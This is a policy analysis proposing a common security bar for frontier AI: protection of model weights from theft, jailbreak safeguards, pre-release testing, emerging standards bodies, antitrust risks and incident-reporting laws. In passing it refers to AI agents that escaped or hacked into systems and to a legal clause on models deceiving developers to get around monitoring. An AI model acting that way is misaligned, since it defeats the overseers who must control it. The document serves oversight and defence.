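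Without a common security bar, the US government has acted case by case. In June it restricted Anthropic's models and asked OpenAI to temporarily hold back GPT-5.6. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls this "a de facto frontier AI licensing scheme". Under this approach, developers can't know beforehand what would satisfy officials.

The table divides the security bar into three parts and gives an illustrative requirement for each. These examples don't come from any organization's draft.

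| Part of the bar | A measurable requirement | A way to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the model from theft | Ten professional hackers can't copy the model in three months | An outside team tries to copy a dummy file of the same size |
| Safeguards against misuse | No universal jailbreak turns up in a published set of attacks, or in a similar set that the tester keeps secret | An independent tester attacks the version that customers use |
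| Testing before release | Evaluators get the model and its safeguards at least 30 days before release, and the developer answers every serious finding | Evaluators confirm the dates, and a digital fingerprint shows whether the developer released the model they tested |

### Protecting the model from theft

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Someone who steals them can bypass all the developer's safeguards by running the model on other computers, without the classifiers or account monitoring, and training away its refusals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) counts protection against theft as part of security, along with stopping outsiders from hijacking or disrupting the system.

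RAND, an American research organisation, proposed five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It defined each level by the strongest attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
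| SL3 | Criminal gangs and malicious insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | About 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

Developers' public claims don't match these levels exactly. The forum post quotes Anthropic as saying that it is "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", including attempts by organised criminals and corporate spies. That sounds like SL3, except that Anthropic's standard leaves out insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights, while RAND's SL3 includes insiders. If the claim is accurate, Anthropic meets SL3 against outsiders but a lower standard against its own staff. Google DeepMind's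 safety framework recommends RAND levels for models with particular dangerous abilities, but a recommendation doesn't show which level the company has reached. A level confirmed by a named auditor would be more useful than either company's statement.

According to the post, SL3 was adequate for the models of its time, because the main danger was that criminals would steal a model and publish it, but real assurance of safety would need SL5. Mythos makes SL3 look less adequate. Defending against the Chinese and Russian military intelligence agencies that reportedly worried Commerce Secretary Lutnick in June would take SL4 or SL5. A government that takes the danger seriously should worry about theft at least as much as about jailbreaks, because a thief gets the whole model. RAND thought that reaching SL5 would take years of work and help from national security agencies, so nobody could meet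 a bar set there today.

SL3 is probably also the highest level that a private auditor could test directly, because a developer can hire ten professional hackers for a few months but not the equivalent of a foreign intelligence service. At higher levels, an auditor would have to inspect individual protections and judge whether together they were enough.

Some of those protections are easy to measure, such as a limit on how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. If the weights take up 2 terabytes (an invented but plausible size) and the limit is 1 megabyte a second, copying them out would take about 23 days, which gives security staff time to notice. At 100 megabytes a second, it would take less than six hours. An auditor can test the limit by trying to move a dummy file. The test is little help against an employee who can switch the limit off, so the developer also needs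 a rule that no one person can do that alone. After the summer's escapes by AI agents, a sensible auditor would also treat the company's own agents as possible insider threats.

### Safeguards against misuse

Developers describe their safeguards in their own terms, often by comparing a model with its predecessor. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, how they compare across models, or how they should strengthen as models grow more capable.

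FAR.AI, the non-profit whose tests appeared earlier, has proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). Under this standard, a developer should use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily discovered jailbreak from a defined set reliably gets help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. The set combines 67 basic techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, into more than 100 million possible attacks. FAR.AI's July tests used samples of these attacks, and only two of the four models withstood them.

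Other developers already run every defence the standard calls for and have described them publicly, so a company that fails can't easily argue that passing is impossible. But FAR.AI doesn't treat a pass as proof of security. Version 1.0 covers no other kinds of harm, and it leaves out attacks that adapt to a model's responses. These attacks are often stronger but cost more to run.

Passing a security test gives only limited assurance. Suppose a tester draws 1,000 attacks at random from 100 million and none works. If a share *p* of all the attacks works, the chance of seeing no success is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of the attacks work, but that could leave nearly 300,000 that do. The pass is still useful, because an attacker picking at random would need more than 300 attempts on average, and a developer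 that monitors accounts would probably notice.

A developer could also train its model to refuse the published attacks without making it much safer against others. FAR.AI says in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that it held some attacks back, and that it plans to update the standard as attacks and defences change. A body that adopted the standard would have to do both, and set a deadline for developers to meet each new version.

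FAR.AI's floor makes models comparable, but it doesn't answer GovAI's question of how safeguards should strengthen with capability. A model with modest hacking skills would face the same attacks and pass mark as one like Mythos 5. The jailbreak ratings that Anthropic and the FMF have drafted could help, since they score how much danger a particular jailbreak adds.

### Testing before release

A common bar could require at least 30 days for outside testing, the period that the June executive order sets as a maximum. Testers may find some flaws in less time, as UK AISI's tests of Fable 5 showed, but they need longer to see how far a flaw extends, and the developer then needs time to fix it.

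More testing time doesn't guarantee a safe release, as Amazon's discovery of a bypass in Fable 5 showed. A rule on testing must therefore specify both how long testing lasts and how the developer must respond to a bad result. Anthropic's promise of early access doesn't specify the response. A developer could fix the flaw, release the model only to verified users, or publish its reasons for going ahead. Each option is easy to check if the bar requires the developer to choose one in writing.

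Developers usually keep adjusting a model and its classifiers until launch day. If evaluators test one version and the public gets another, the results may no longer apply. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the model's files, would reveal any change, however trivial, so the bar would need to define which changes require a new test. It should probably require one when developers retrain the model, but not when they correct a single false alarm in a classifier.

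### Choices that decide how strict the bar is

A security bar can prescribe an outcome, such as resisting ten hackers for three months, or a process, such as having two people approve any access to the model weights. An auditor can check a process quickly, but a company can follow every step and still be insecure. Outcomes are closer to what the public cares about and leave developers free to find cheaper methods, but they are expensive to test, and a developer may pass by luck. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risk. A bar made only of processes would not meet that objection. A mixture seems best. The bar would prescribe outcomes where a test exists, as it does for known jailbreaks, and processes for threats that are too dangerous or expensive to simulate.

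The bar could also have one level or several. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts twelve companies with published safety policies. The policies METR first studied in 2024 all used capability thresholds, which require stronger protection for a model with a certain dangerous ability. Capability is the right thing to measure, but a company often can't know it until it has trained the model, so governments have used computing power as a stand-in. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the EU presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations pose a systemic risk, while President Biden's executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. Computing power is easy to work out before training starts, but a threshold based on it misses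 smaller models that better methods have made dangerous.

A workable design would use computing power to decide which developers must test their models, and the test results to decide how much protection each model needs. FAR.AI's floor could apply to every model above the computing threshold, with SL3 or higher only for those that show serious cyber or biological abilities. A single level would be simpler, but it would be either too weak for Mythos 5 or needlessly expensive for a model that has little ability to write exploits.

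Self-declaration is cheap and quick, and a false public statement can damage a company's reputation, but outsiders rarely discover that a claim about internal security is false until someone breaks in. An outside audit is better evidence if the auditor can see the actual systems and the company can't switch to a more lenient auditor the next year. Companies may be reluctant to let auditors look for problems that could lead to penalties, so *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a safe harbour under which a company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it could receive a reduced penalty or none, except in serious or bad-faith cases.

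### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download and run it. Securing those weights against theft no longer serves a purpose, and users can train away the model's refusals or run it without classifiers, so the parts of the bar that cover theft and safeguards lose most of their effect. The developer also can't recall the model if someone later finds a danger, and a fix like Anthropic's June classifier would reach only the people who chose to install it.

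A security standard for open-weight models would have to rely almost entirely on testing before release. Evaluators would have to remove the safeguards themselves, retrain the model to bring out its dangerous abilities, and measure how much it adds to what attackers can already do. If it adds a lot, the developer could keep the model on its own servers or train a new version without the most dangerous material. The pass mark should arguably be stricter than for a hosted model, since the released files never change and attackers will have years to improve their methods against them.

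One argument against a strict rule is that open models have large benefits. Researchers can study them, small firms can adapt them, and defenders can use them without sending sensitive code to another company. Another is that if only some countries applied the rule, developers elsewhere would keep publishing. An American security bar for open-weight models would not have stopped the release of Kimi K2.7, the Chinese model that matched Fable 5's findings in Anthropic's June tests. Cloud companies and public agencies could still refuse to use models that fail the bar.

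### The bodies that could set it

Several bodies have begun work that overlaps with a common bar. The table shows their position in early December 2026.

| Body or agreement | What it covers | Who takes part | What happens to a company that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House testing framework | Tests of a model's hacking ability before release | The US government and developers that volunteer | No announced penalty |
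| September accord | Internal controls on models' behaviour, with an outside auditor | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI | No announced penalty |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Testing, incident reports, auditors' qualifications | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Undisclosed |
| Frontier Model Forum | Technical guidance, information sharing, draft jailbreak ratings | Its member companies | No announced penalty |
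| Paris Call | Evaluations, incident warnings, ways to shut models down | Governments, researchers and companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI | No announced penalty |

Press descriptions of these efforts don't mention a required level of protection against model theft. That is a large omission, because a stolen model would be very valuable to a foreign government.

#### The White House testing framework

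*US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in July officials working on the testing framework were discussing with developers its benchmarks, timelines and who should get access to new models at home and abroad. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 4 August that the White House had met the June order's deadline.

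White House officials had invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta to review a draft AI safety framework. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported that officials had published no details of how companies would submit models, how testers would examine them or what recommendations might follow. CBS News reported on 10 September that the framework was still unpublished.

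Officials have good reason to keep the test questions secret, because developers could train on them. That reason doesn't apply to the rules about which models need testing, how long testing takes and what counts as a bad result. A developer that wasn't at the meeting can't try to meet a standard it hasn't read, and outsiders can't tell whether officials treat companies equally. The framework also covers only cyber abilities, so a model with dangerous biological abilities could pass.

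#### The September accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord that Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor check them, and form a board committee to review the auditors' reports. Trump described the accord as "morally binding". Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* quotes this line from its text: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

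Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that the country should trust self-policing so much. His colleague Shri Narayanan thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start.

CNA reports that officials and the companies agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim" for its independent board committee to have met.

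These dates make the accord easier to check than it was in September. On January 1, for example, an outsider can ask whether Meta has an auditor. But the auditors will start work a month before the standards are due, and the phrase "minimum internal standards" suggests that each company may write its own. The six companies could then each pass a different test. The controls respond to the summer's runaway agents and are meant mainly to stop a model from hacking or entering systems in unexpected ways, so they won't necessarily make a model harder to jailbreak or steal.

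#### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees US brokers. He wrote that funding should be substantial and come mostly from industry, to pay for skilled staff and computing power. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

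The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported later that month that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The group, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), would support outside testing before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, define how companies should carry out their voluntary promises, and set qualifications for auditors. Stocktwits' *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* adds that the planners disagree about whether SAFA should also run tests itself. Some of them think the Commerce Department's testing centre lacks the resources to test thoroughly.

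The companies first wanted federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The White House told the three companies to find consensus in the industry first. SAFA's enforcement powers remain undisclosed.

Without the government, SAFA would be much less like FINRA than the comparison implies. US law requires nearly every broker that deals with the public to join FINRA. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. FINRA can fine or expel a broker, and an expelled broker generally can't stay in the business. But a developer that left SAFA could keep selling its models unless customers or governments required membership.

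SAFA could gain some force without a statute. The federal government could buy only from members in good standing, as FAR.AI suggests for its own standard, or insurers could charge non-members more. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* said in July that industry and the administration might soon agree on a FINRA-style regulator, and argued that early design choices would determine whether it worked. The design has since lost federal oversight, which is a serious weakness, though some company representatives still hope for a relationship with the government later.

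#### The Frontier Model Forum

The FMF could presumably write a common bar sooner than a body that doesn't exist yet. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic helped found the FMF, so their plan for another body suggests they want something it doesn't provide. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, 李's Chinese summary of The Information's article, describes SAFA as an attempt to create a stronger mechanism that could take part directly in testing. It also cites someone who has worked with the FMF and is sceptical, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by founding another organisation.

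The FMF could develop the tests and SAFA could decide who has passed. One reason to separate these jobs is that the FMF also has a role in sharing jailbreaks, and companies may be less willing to tell it about their failures if it also decides whether they pass.

#### The Paris Call

On 9 November President Macron of France brought together governments, companies and researchers, who agreed on the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) gives the fullest account of its terms. Participants promised a common framework for evaluating risks that covers loss of control and misuse in cyberattacks and weapons. They would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Developers promised to disclose known risks, build ways to shut down their models and let qualified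 independent experts evaluate those models. Governments plan confidential channels through which whistleblowers can report serious risks.

The standard format and shared repository may be the most practical part. Most results now reach the public through the companies that were tested. Results in the same format would show which tests each model had and had not undergone.

The French announcement included neither a timetable nor sanctions (Libnanews, 2026). CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the call lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). Governments also don't fully agree on how to monitor models, and Japan's prime minister stressed that states could take different approaches.

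Other governments have their own plans. Britain wants leaders to ratify a global AI agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. Australia announced on 10 November that it would legislate for mandatory security controls, independent evaluations and rapid incident reports, with a regulator and significant penalties. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) notes that Australia has not yet published a draft law or said which companies would be covered. If several countries pass their own laws, developers may come to prefer one common bar.

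### When do rivals break competition law by agreeing on standards?

The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually judge safety standards by weighing their benefits against the harm to competition, because buyers gain when products are safe and comparable. They are much harsher on rivals who fix prices or divide up customers. Developers could probably defend an agreement to run the same tests, but agreeing to delay their next models by six months, or to persuade cloud companies not to host anyone who failed the tests, would carry far more legal risk.

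*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) shows how companies can use a safety standard to block a competing product. Builders run electrical wires through tubes, which for years were made of steel. In 1980 a private association whose electrical code many states adopted as law considered approving plastic tubes. Steel producers recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The producers had raised safety concerns about plastic in fires, but the Supreme Court held that they could be liable for packing the vote. In an earlier case, *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the standards body itself was held liable after volunteers with ties to one manufacturer used its name to suggest that a competitor's boiler part was unsafe.

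SAFA could face similar claims if, for example, engineers from its founding companies decided that a competitor's safeguards had failed. Under a 2004 law, courts must weigh the benefits of a standards organisation's work, and an organisation that notifies the authorities can limit the damages it would owe. To qualify, it must follow open, balanced and transparent procedures. The law protects the organisation but not the companies that take part in it. The exemption in the 2015 cyber information-sharing law doesn't protect those companies here either, because it covers only exchanges about cyber threats.

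FINRA's members also have a defence because courts have held that securities law displaces competition law where the SEC actively supervises the conduct and the two would conflict. The companies lost the best argument for a similar defence when they lost federal oversight for SAFA. Congress could exempt only safety testing and security standards from competition law, and a cautious version would exclude prices, customers and release dates.

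A bar that members must meet is also harder to justify under European competition law. The European Commission's guidelines treat a standard as generally lawful if anyone may participate in setting it, the procedure is transparent and companies have no obligation to comply. A mandatory bar fails the last condition. It might still be lawful, but whoever set it would have to show that its benefits outweigh the harm to competition.

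### Could incumbents use the bar to shut out competitors?

In September, Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Cohere is one of the twelve companies that METR lists as having published safety policies, and Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails. He objects to "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

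Even a fair rule can favour large companies, because much of the cost of security doesn't depend on a company's size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that meeting the bar costs $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, and 20% for one with sales of $100 million. The large company might support a bar it considered unnecessary, because the bar would hurt its smaller rivals more.

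One reply is to apply the expensive requirements only to models with dangerous abilities, which few small companies can train today. According to the Chinese summary, Meta and many developers of open models aren't expected to be in SAFA's first round of evaluations, although they could come under its standards if their models reached the relevant thresholds. But developers would then have a reason to influence the thresholds, which SAFA would set. Its founders could place one just above the abilities of their own cheaper products and just below those of a competitor's best open model.

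Another reply is that the present weaknesses aren't confined to newcomers. The two models that did badly in FAR.AI's July tests came from Google and SpaceXAI, both very large companies, and Google is one of SAFA's three founders. Google would have had trouble with an honest misuse test before Cohere did. The big firms' interests also differ. According to the same summary, the federal version of the plan stalled after Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it.

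Both replies still leave a need for rules about who decides. Smaller developers, open-model developers and customers could have votes on the standard, and a company that failed could appeal to someone outside the industry. Public funding could pay for small firms' tests. FINRA's rules require more public members than industry members on its board. The people reportedly considered to lead SAFA include Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and technology advisers from both the Biden and Trump administrations, none of them executives of the founding companies. One possible scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, advises the Commerce Department's testing centre and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. He is well qualified, but his OpenAI role would give a competitor whose model failed some reason to ask for a different judge.

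## What does the law already require?

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 are in force, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. These laws apply to every developer above a certain size, whereas the standards that developers and governments are now drafting will bind only the companies that accept them. All four laws require developers to report incidents, but mostly ones that have already harmed someone.

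### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses such a risk. Article 55 requires these developers to test their models (including by attacking them), reduce the risks they find, and protect the models from cyberattack. They must also report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026.

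The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

The Act doesn't say how many days "undue delay" means. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, does. Its Safety and Security chapter, written for developers of systemic-risk models, sets a deadline for each kind of incident, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved:

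- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights

Companies must obey the Act whether or not they sign the Code, which is voluntary. A signatory can point to the Code to show that it complies with Article 55, whereas a company that hasn't signed must convince the Commission by some other means. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused. The five-day deadline therefore does not apply to Meta, but Meta still has to report serious incidents, and the Commission may interpret "undue delay" more strictly than the Code does.

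The Code also protects some of the people who find jailbreaks. Signatories agree to let selected independent evaluators study their most capable models after release, and not to sue those evaluators for testing or publishing in good faith. A developer can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days, unless publishing would materially increase the risk. The non-disclosure agreements in the closed bounty programmes have no such limit. But this protection covers only evaluators the developer has accepted, so it doesn't cover an outsider who finds a jailbreak by chance.

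### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heaviest duties apply to large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, uses outside testers, protects unreleased model weights and responds to incidents. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model.

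METR found that many developers were already publishing safety policies voluntarily. California made this compulsory for large developers and required them to follow their own frameworks, but it set no minimum for what a framework must achieve. A company could therefore comply by promising weak safeguards and delivering them. A New York bill would have the state set minimum standards for the frameworks. According to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026), the bill went to a Senate committee in May.

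California requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can take four forms:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

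The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. It covers only foreseeable risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. Information publicly available in a similar form doesn't count. Similarly, a jailbreak that adds nothing new scores 0 in the jailbreak ratings.

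New York and Illinois use almost the same definitions as California. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's four kinds of incident nearly word for word. The New York State Senate's bill text, like California's law, counts the theft of model weights as an incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury.

The first version of New York's law went further. National Law Review lists theft of weights, "critical failure of technical or administrative controls" and unauthorised use of a model among the incidents that version covered. An incident counted only if it provided evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to have been hurt. A serious jailbreak might well have qualified as a failure of controls. The first version also allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according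 to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. An amendment signed on 27 March 2026 removed the wider list of incidents and brought the law closer to California's.

California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they have enough facts to reasonably believe that one has occurred. In all three states, developers must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

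Lawyers disagree about how well the three laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard, while *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), written before Illinois acted, calls New York's law "another unique state standard". The differences are easy to manage for incident reports, at least, because the definitions nearly match and a developer that reports to all three states within 72 hours will meet every deadline.

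Of the three states, only Illinois requires an audit, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. But the audit mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the law's section on frameworks and transparency, so an auditor could confirm that a developer follows its framework without judging whether the framework is good.

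### The reporting rules compared

In the table, a critical safety incident means one of the four events above. The New York entries draw on a summary by IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Is it confidential? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code's deadlines | A serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach under the Code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
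| California SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | The Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority | Exempt from public records requests; officials may share it within government | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
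| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | The state emergency agency and the attorney general; for the 24-hour report, a suitable authority | As in California | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Anthropic's promise of June 2026 | A "significant" jailbreak or misuse pattern, as judged by Anthropic | "Quickly" | "Appropriate government counterparts" | Not stated | None stated, though the Commerce Department said it could reconsider lifting its controls |

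For a developer with revenue of $20 billion a year (an invented figure), the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation would equal 26 minutes of revenue. In all three states, the fines for failing to report apply only to large developers, although smaller companies that train frontier models must report too.

The confidentiality rules keep reports from the press and the public but not from other officials. California may pass a report to the federal government after considering the risks to trade secrets and security, and SB 53 doesn't prevent the Commerce Department from using it as grounds to restrict the model. If a restriction would cost a developer $100 million, a 1% chance of one has an expected cost of $1 million, as much as the largest fine for not reporting. Developers have other reasons to obey the law, but the fine alone gives them little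 incentive to report.

The three states ask for a short report giving the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a plain description of it. The report doesn't have to identify a customer, so the privacy laws that complicate reports about individual users should seldom be an obstacle.

### Which events must a developer report?

The table below shows how these rules apply to three events if all three state laws are in force and the developer has signed the EU's Code.

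| Rule | A researcher finds a serious jailbreak before anyone is harmed | A criminal group uses a jailbroken model | Someone steals model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | No incident report, but perhaps an updated safety report | Yes, if it causes serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes, within five days under the Code |
| California, New York and Illinois | No | Only if a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Only if death or bodily injury results |
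| Anthropic's promise | Yes, if "significant" | Yes, if the pattern is "significant" | The promise doesn't mention theft |

#### A jailbreak found by a researcher

None of the three states requires a report of the first event, because nobody has been hurt and the clause on deception covers a model that deceives its developer, whereas in a jailbreak the user gets around the safeguards. Even a universal jailbreak that unlocked expert help with biological weapons would not have to be reported if the researcher told only the developer.

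The deception clause shows that legislators were willing to require reports of a danger before it caused harm. They could have treated a serious jailbreak the same way, and New York's first version arguably did. One reason not to is that developers receive many trivial jailbreak reports, and in 2025 the industry had no common severity rating that a statute could refer to.

In the EU, the Code could indirectly require its signatories to tell the AI Office about a jailbreak. Signatories give the Office a report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable, and they must update it if they have reasonable grounds to think this explanation no longer holds. A universal jailbreak of a dangerous model could meet that test, since the explanation usually relies on the safeguards. But a developer that fixes the jailbreak quickly might decide that its explanation still holds, and the Code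 doesn't list jailbreaks as incidents to report in their own right.

California protects some employees who tell officials about dangers that their company doesn't have to report. Developers may not punish them for telling the state attorney general or a federal authority about a "specific and substantial danger" arising from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, who need only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists. An engineer in such a role who thought the developer was ignoring a dangerous jailbreak could therefore report it before anyone was hurt. An outside researcher who found the jailbreak would not be protected, because the clause applies only to employees.

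Anthropic's promise therefore covers something the statutes mostly leave out. The promise is valuable for the most serious jailbreaks, though Amazon's June finding might have gone unreported under both it and the state laws.

#### A criminal group using a jailbroken model

The state laws cover the second event less often than one might expect. According to Anthropic, people chose the targets and approved the main steps in the 2025 hacking campaign that relied on Claude. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. If another group repeated the campaign, the developer could argue that its human organisers put it outside the definition, even if it did more than $1 billion of damage.

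The law treats weapons differently, because it covers expert-level help from a model whether or not a person directs the model. But a developer must report that help only if it results in harm. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Anthropic disclosed in September that it had shut down several efforts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons. The public learned of these efforts because Anthropic chose to disclose them. California law did not require the company to report them if nobody was harmed.

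The 24-hour rule doesn't fill this gap, because it applies only to something that is already a critical safety incident. A chatbot user who plans to shoot people poses an imminent risk of death, but the case doesn't fit any clause of that definition. The European rules are broader because they have no 50-victim threshold and apply whether or not a person was directing the model. One death to which a model contributed indirectly could be enough, and the Code counts cyberattacks among the serious breaches with a five-day reporting deadline. But the European rules also depend mostly on harm that has already occurred, whereas Anthropic's promise covers misuse patterns as soon as the company spots them.

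#### Stolen weights

The gap is widest for theft. If a foreign intelligence agency copied the weights of Mythos 5, the state laws would not require Anthropic to report it unless someone was later killed or injured. By then the thief might have been running the model for months without any safeguards. The EU's Code gives signatories five days to report such a theft.

The narrow wording may have been deliberate. SB 53's whistleblower protections use a second definition of a critical safety incident, under which a theft of weights also counts if it causes "damage to, or loss of, property". The legislature left those words out of the definition that governs reports. US securities rules adopted in 2023 may impose another duty, but only on developers with traded shares, which must tell investors about a material cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material.

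Anthropic's public promise doesn't fill the gap, because it doesn't mention theft. Anthropic would probably call the FBI if someone stole its best model, since it would want help, and the Commerce Secretary may believe that the company's promise to report "any malicious activity" includes theft. But theft is probably the easiest of the three events to write into a law, because it is rare, the developer can usually recognise it without a severity rating, and a short report would reveal little that the thief didn't know.

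### When a promise becomes enforceable

State law can give voluntary promises legal force. A large developer that doesn't follow its own framework faces the same fine as one that fails to report an incident. If Anthropic promised in its framework to tell the federal government about every universal jailbreak within three days, California's attorney general could sue it for breaking that promise. Anthropic could later remove the promise, but it would have to publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

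Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. A company that falsely announced it had notified officials of a dangerous jailbreak would probably violate this rule. The rule exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, so a developer that made a sincere promise and later changed its plans would probably not violate it.

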